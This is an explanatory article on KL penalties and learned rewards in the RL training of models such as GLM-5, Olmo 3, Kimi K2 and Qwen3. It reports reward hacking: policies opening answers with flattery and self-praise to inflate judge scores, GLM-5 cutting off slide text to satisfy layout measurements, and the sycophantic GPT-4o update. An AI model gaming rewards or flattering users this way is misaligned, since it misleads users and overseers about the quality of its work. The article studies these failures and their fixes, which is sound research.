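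### GLM: no penalty for reasoning, no stated setting for chat

Ackermann and colleagues cite two reports as evidence that developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or an LLM judge. One of the reports is *GLM-4.5* (2025), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Zhipu uses GRPO without the KL term in the reasoning stage and doesn't explain why.

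The general stage that follows has several parts. One uses about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. Its reward comes partly from a reward model trained on human preferences and partly from an AI grader, which uses different rubrics for questions with and without a known answer. Another part trains the model to follow complex instructions, with a reward that combines fixed rules, a reward model and a model that writes critiques. Zhipu gives no KL setting for any of these parts, so the general stage may have been KL-free as well, or it may have restored the KL penalty.

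Zhipu looked for exploitation in the instruction-following part. In a run on that part alone, the score on SysBench, a benchmark of how well a model obeys its system instructions, rose together with the reward. The researchers saw no clear evidence of hacking up to about 1,000 steps, which they credit to the mixture of rewards. Quality fell sooner in several of the experimental runs against a single judge, although step counts are only roughly comparable because batch sizes differ. SysBench also tests the same skill that the run trained, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal padding or false claims.

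The general stage ends with training against faults such as mixed languages and endless repetition, which appear in less than 1% of outputs. Penalizing them during ordinary training is inefficient because the policy rarely produces them, so Zhipu collected prompts that tend to trigger them. The same method could help find and penalize a known exploit while it is still rare.

*GLM-5* (2026) says its reasoning stage leaves out the KL term to speed up improvement. The software that generates responses and the software that trains on them can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and the loss discards tokens for which one probability is more than twice the other. This threshold is the β = 2 in the loss, which is not a KL coefficient. The loss also has a clip, which is inactive if, as Zhipu writes, training is entirely on-policy, meaning that every update uses responses from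 the current policy.

Some rewards in this KL-free stage don't come from rules, so "KL-free for reasoning" no longer implies purely rule-based grading. The stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools, and Zhipu assigns "judge models or evaluation systems" to each source of questions to decide whether answers are correct. The report doesn't specify which questions go to a judge model or whether the judge sees a reference answer. A reference answer would make judging easier but wouldn't rule out exploitation, since policies have used a single character to fool judges that had one.

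For the general stage, Zhipu combines rules with two kinds of learned reward and describes a trade-off between the two. A reward model that outputs a single score grades consistently and trains the policy efficiently, but is easier to exploit through superficial patterns. An LLM judge is harder to exploit this way, but its grades vary more. The report gives no measurements to support this comparison, and it doesn't give the stage's KL setting or length.

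Zhipu adds answers by human experts as examples of good style, because optimizing against model-written text tends to produce wordy and formulaic prose.

GLM-5's training then ends with a stage that brings KL distance back in another form. The final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers, each on prompts from its own stage, and the advantage of a token is

$$\hat{A} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi_\theta}$$

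A token to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.4 and the policy 0.1 gets an advantage of 1.39. The average advantage over the policy's own samples is the negative of its KL divergence from the teacher, so this training only moves the policy closer to the teacher. Zhipu uses the stage to recover skills that later training had weakened. On a mathematics prompt, it could undo damage like the Codeforces decline in DeepSeek's plot. On a chat prompt, the teacher would be the checkpoint already trained on the learned rewards, and the policy would copy any exploits that checkpoint had learned.

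### Olmo 3: judge scores in a KL-free run

Ackermann and colleagues' other example is *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its models, data and code. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the earlier OLMo 2 models, describes a final training stage that used verifiable rewards on math problems and prompts that set constraints.

The training curves for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, all from the same run, show scores on rule-based tasks (mathematics, code and instruction following) and from two verifiers of general quality. These verifiers are presumably LLM judges, because no rule can grade quality in general. If the run had no KL penalty, as Ackermann and colleagues' citation implies, Olmo 3 is the clearest published case of a developer extending a KL-free recipe to learned rewards.

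The KL distance from the reference model grows gradually during the run. Responses get longer and then level off, mathematics scores rise steadily, code scores fluctuate, and both general-quality scores keep climbing. The developers conclude that overall response quality improved. The general-quality curves only weakly support this, since they plot the rewards that the policy was trained to maximize. The gradual growth in KL distance is mildly reassuring, because the distance surged in Zhao and colleagues' collapse. But a policy can learn a fluent exploit within a few nats of the reference model, so a smooth curve doesn't rule one out.

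The developers had to keep running the reference model to plot how far the policy had moved from it, although dropping the KL penalty usually removes the need to run that model.

### Kimi K2 and Qwen3

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) penalizes the policy for moving away from the version that generated the current batch. Moonshot doesn't disclose the penalty's strength. Because that version changes with every batch, the penalty, like clipping, makes each step smaller but doesn't keep the policy near its starting point.

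Kimi K2 judges its own responses to open-ended requests, comparing them in pairs against general rubrics, rubrics people wrote for particular prompts, and rubrics intended to prevent reward hacking. Moonshot keeps the judge up to date by also training it on the current policy's responses to tasks with verifiable answers. Better judgment on these tasks is meant to carry over to open-ended ones. If it does, the judge improves along with the policy, which addresses the problem of a stale reward. It doesn't obviously help with errors the model makes both when writing responses and when judging them.

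Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning stage with 3,995 problems, followed by a general stage with more than 20 kinds of task. Rewards in the general stage come from rules, a judge that compares answers with a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. The report gives no KL setting for either stage. After the general stage, the model did slightly worse on hard mathematics and programming. The Qwen team attributes this to the wider range of tasks and accepted the trade-off. Reasoning scores can therefore fall for reasons other than reward hacking. The Codeforces decline at DeepSeek counts as evidence of hacking mainly because the helpfulness reward was rising at the same time.

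### The settings side by side

| Recipe | KL penalty for reasoning | KL penalty for general tasks | Learned reward | How long it is used | Hacking reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | Probably the same; not restated | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Last 400 of 1,700 steps | Yes, of the helpfulness model |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Weak or none for mathematics | Varies by domain; values not disclosed | LLM judge with a rubric per prompt | One mixed stage of thousands of steps | None described |
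| GLM-4.5 | None | Not disclosed | Reward model, rubric grader, critique model | About 1,000 steps shown for one part | No clear evidence in that part |
| GLM-5 | None | Not disclosed | Reward models and LLM judges; some judges in the reasoning stage | Not disclosed | Only of layout measurements for slides |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | None | Apparently none | Two verifiers of general quality | Throughout the run | No sign in the training curves |
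| Kimi K2 | Toward the previous batch's policy; strength not disclosed | Same objective | The model's own comparisons, with rubrics | Not disclosed | Rubrics target known exploits |
| Qwen3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Reward model, and a judge with reference answers | Not disclosed | None described |

No row in the table combines a learned reward with a KL penalty known to be strong. DeepSeek-R1's coefficient of 0.001 would hardly restrain an exploit under the idealized formula, and the other recipes either have no penalty or don't report its coefficient. The table suggests that developers at these companies don't rely on a KL penalty as their main defense, or at least not on one they consider worth describing.

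These recipes don't show that the KL penalty is unnecessary, because their developers changed many things at once and could discard failed runs without reporting them. An empty cell in the hacking column may mean that no hacking occurred, that nobody looked for it, or that the company chose not to publish it. DeepSeek published one plot of hacking but no second run with a stronger penalty, so we can't tell whether a larger β would have made it safe to train with the learned reward for more than 400 steps.

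### Exploits that developers noticed

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) gives the most detailed account of exploitation in a rubric-based recipe. It trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs, the policy raised its grades by opening answers with praise for the user or the question and by adding remarks on how good and complete its own answer was.

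The researchers stopped to examine responses with suspiciously high rewards, wrote a separate rubric that penalizes the patterns they found, and applied it in all later stages. They report that training then stayed stable for longer.

Moonshot's rubrics against hacking forbid almost the same two habits. A Kimi K2 response may not begin with a compliment or explain why it is a good response. The similarity between the two developers' rules suggests that LLM judges commonly overrate responses that contain flattery or self-praise. Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases fit this explanation, since self-praise did more damage than any other exploit.

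Rules of this kind work only against exploits that someone has already noticed, and they can push the policy toward other exploits. Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics discourage the policy from qualifying or commenting on its own answers, so they may favor answers that sound confident even when a question is ambiguous.

Exploits are easier to fix when a program computes the reward. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make presentation slides, and part of the reward came from measurements of the rendered page, such as the width and height of each element. The policy learned to satisfy the measurements by cutting off text that didn't fit or by distorting the spacing. Zhipu changed the rendering software to prevent this. The share of pages with the correct proportions rose from 40% to 92%, and human evaluators preferred GLM-5's slides to GLM-4.5's 67.5% of the time. A judge has no comparable code to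 correct, and Liu and colleagues tried to repair their gold judge by changing its prompt, but failed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One such failure reached the public on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

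OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals, and the weight of each affects the result. For this update, it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it notes can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays accurate:

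| Response | Main signal | User ratings | Total with 20% weight on ratings | Total with 50% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one when the ratings have more than a third of the weight. Above that threshold, more training makes the model more flattering, and the total reward keeps rising.

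GPT-4o was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI disclosed no KL setting, so the case is not direct evidence about KL-free recipes. A KL penalty might not have helped much, because it is weakest against behavior that the reference model readily produces, and ordinary chat models already flatter users fairly often.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the other results. The user trial, like the new reward, depended on users' approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval too easily. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when quantitative results look good.
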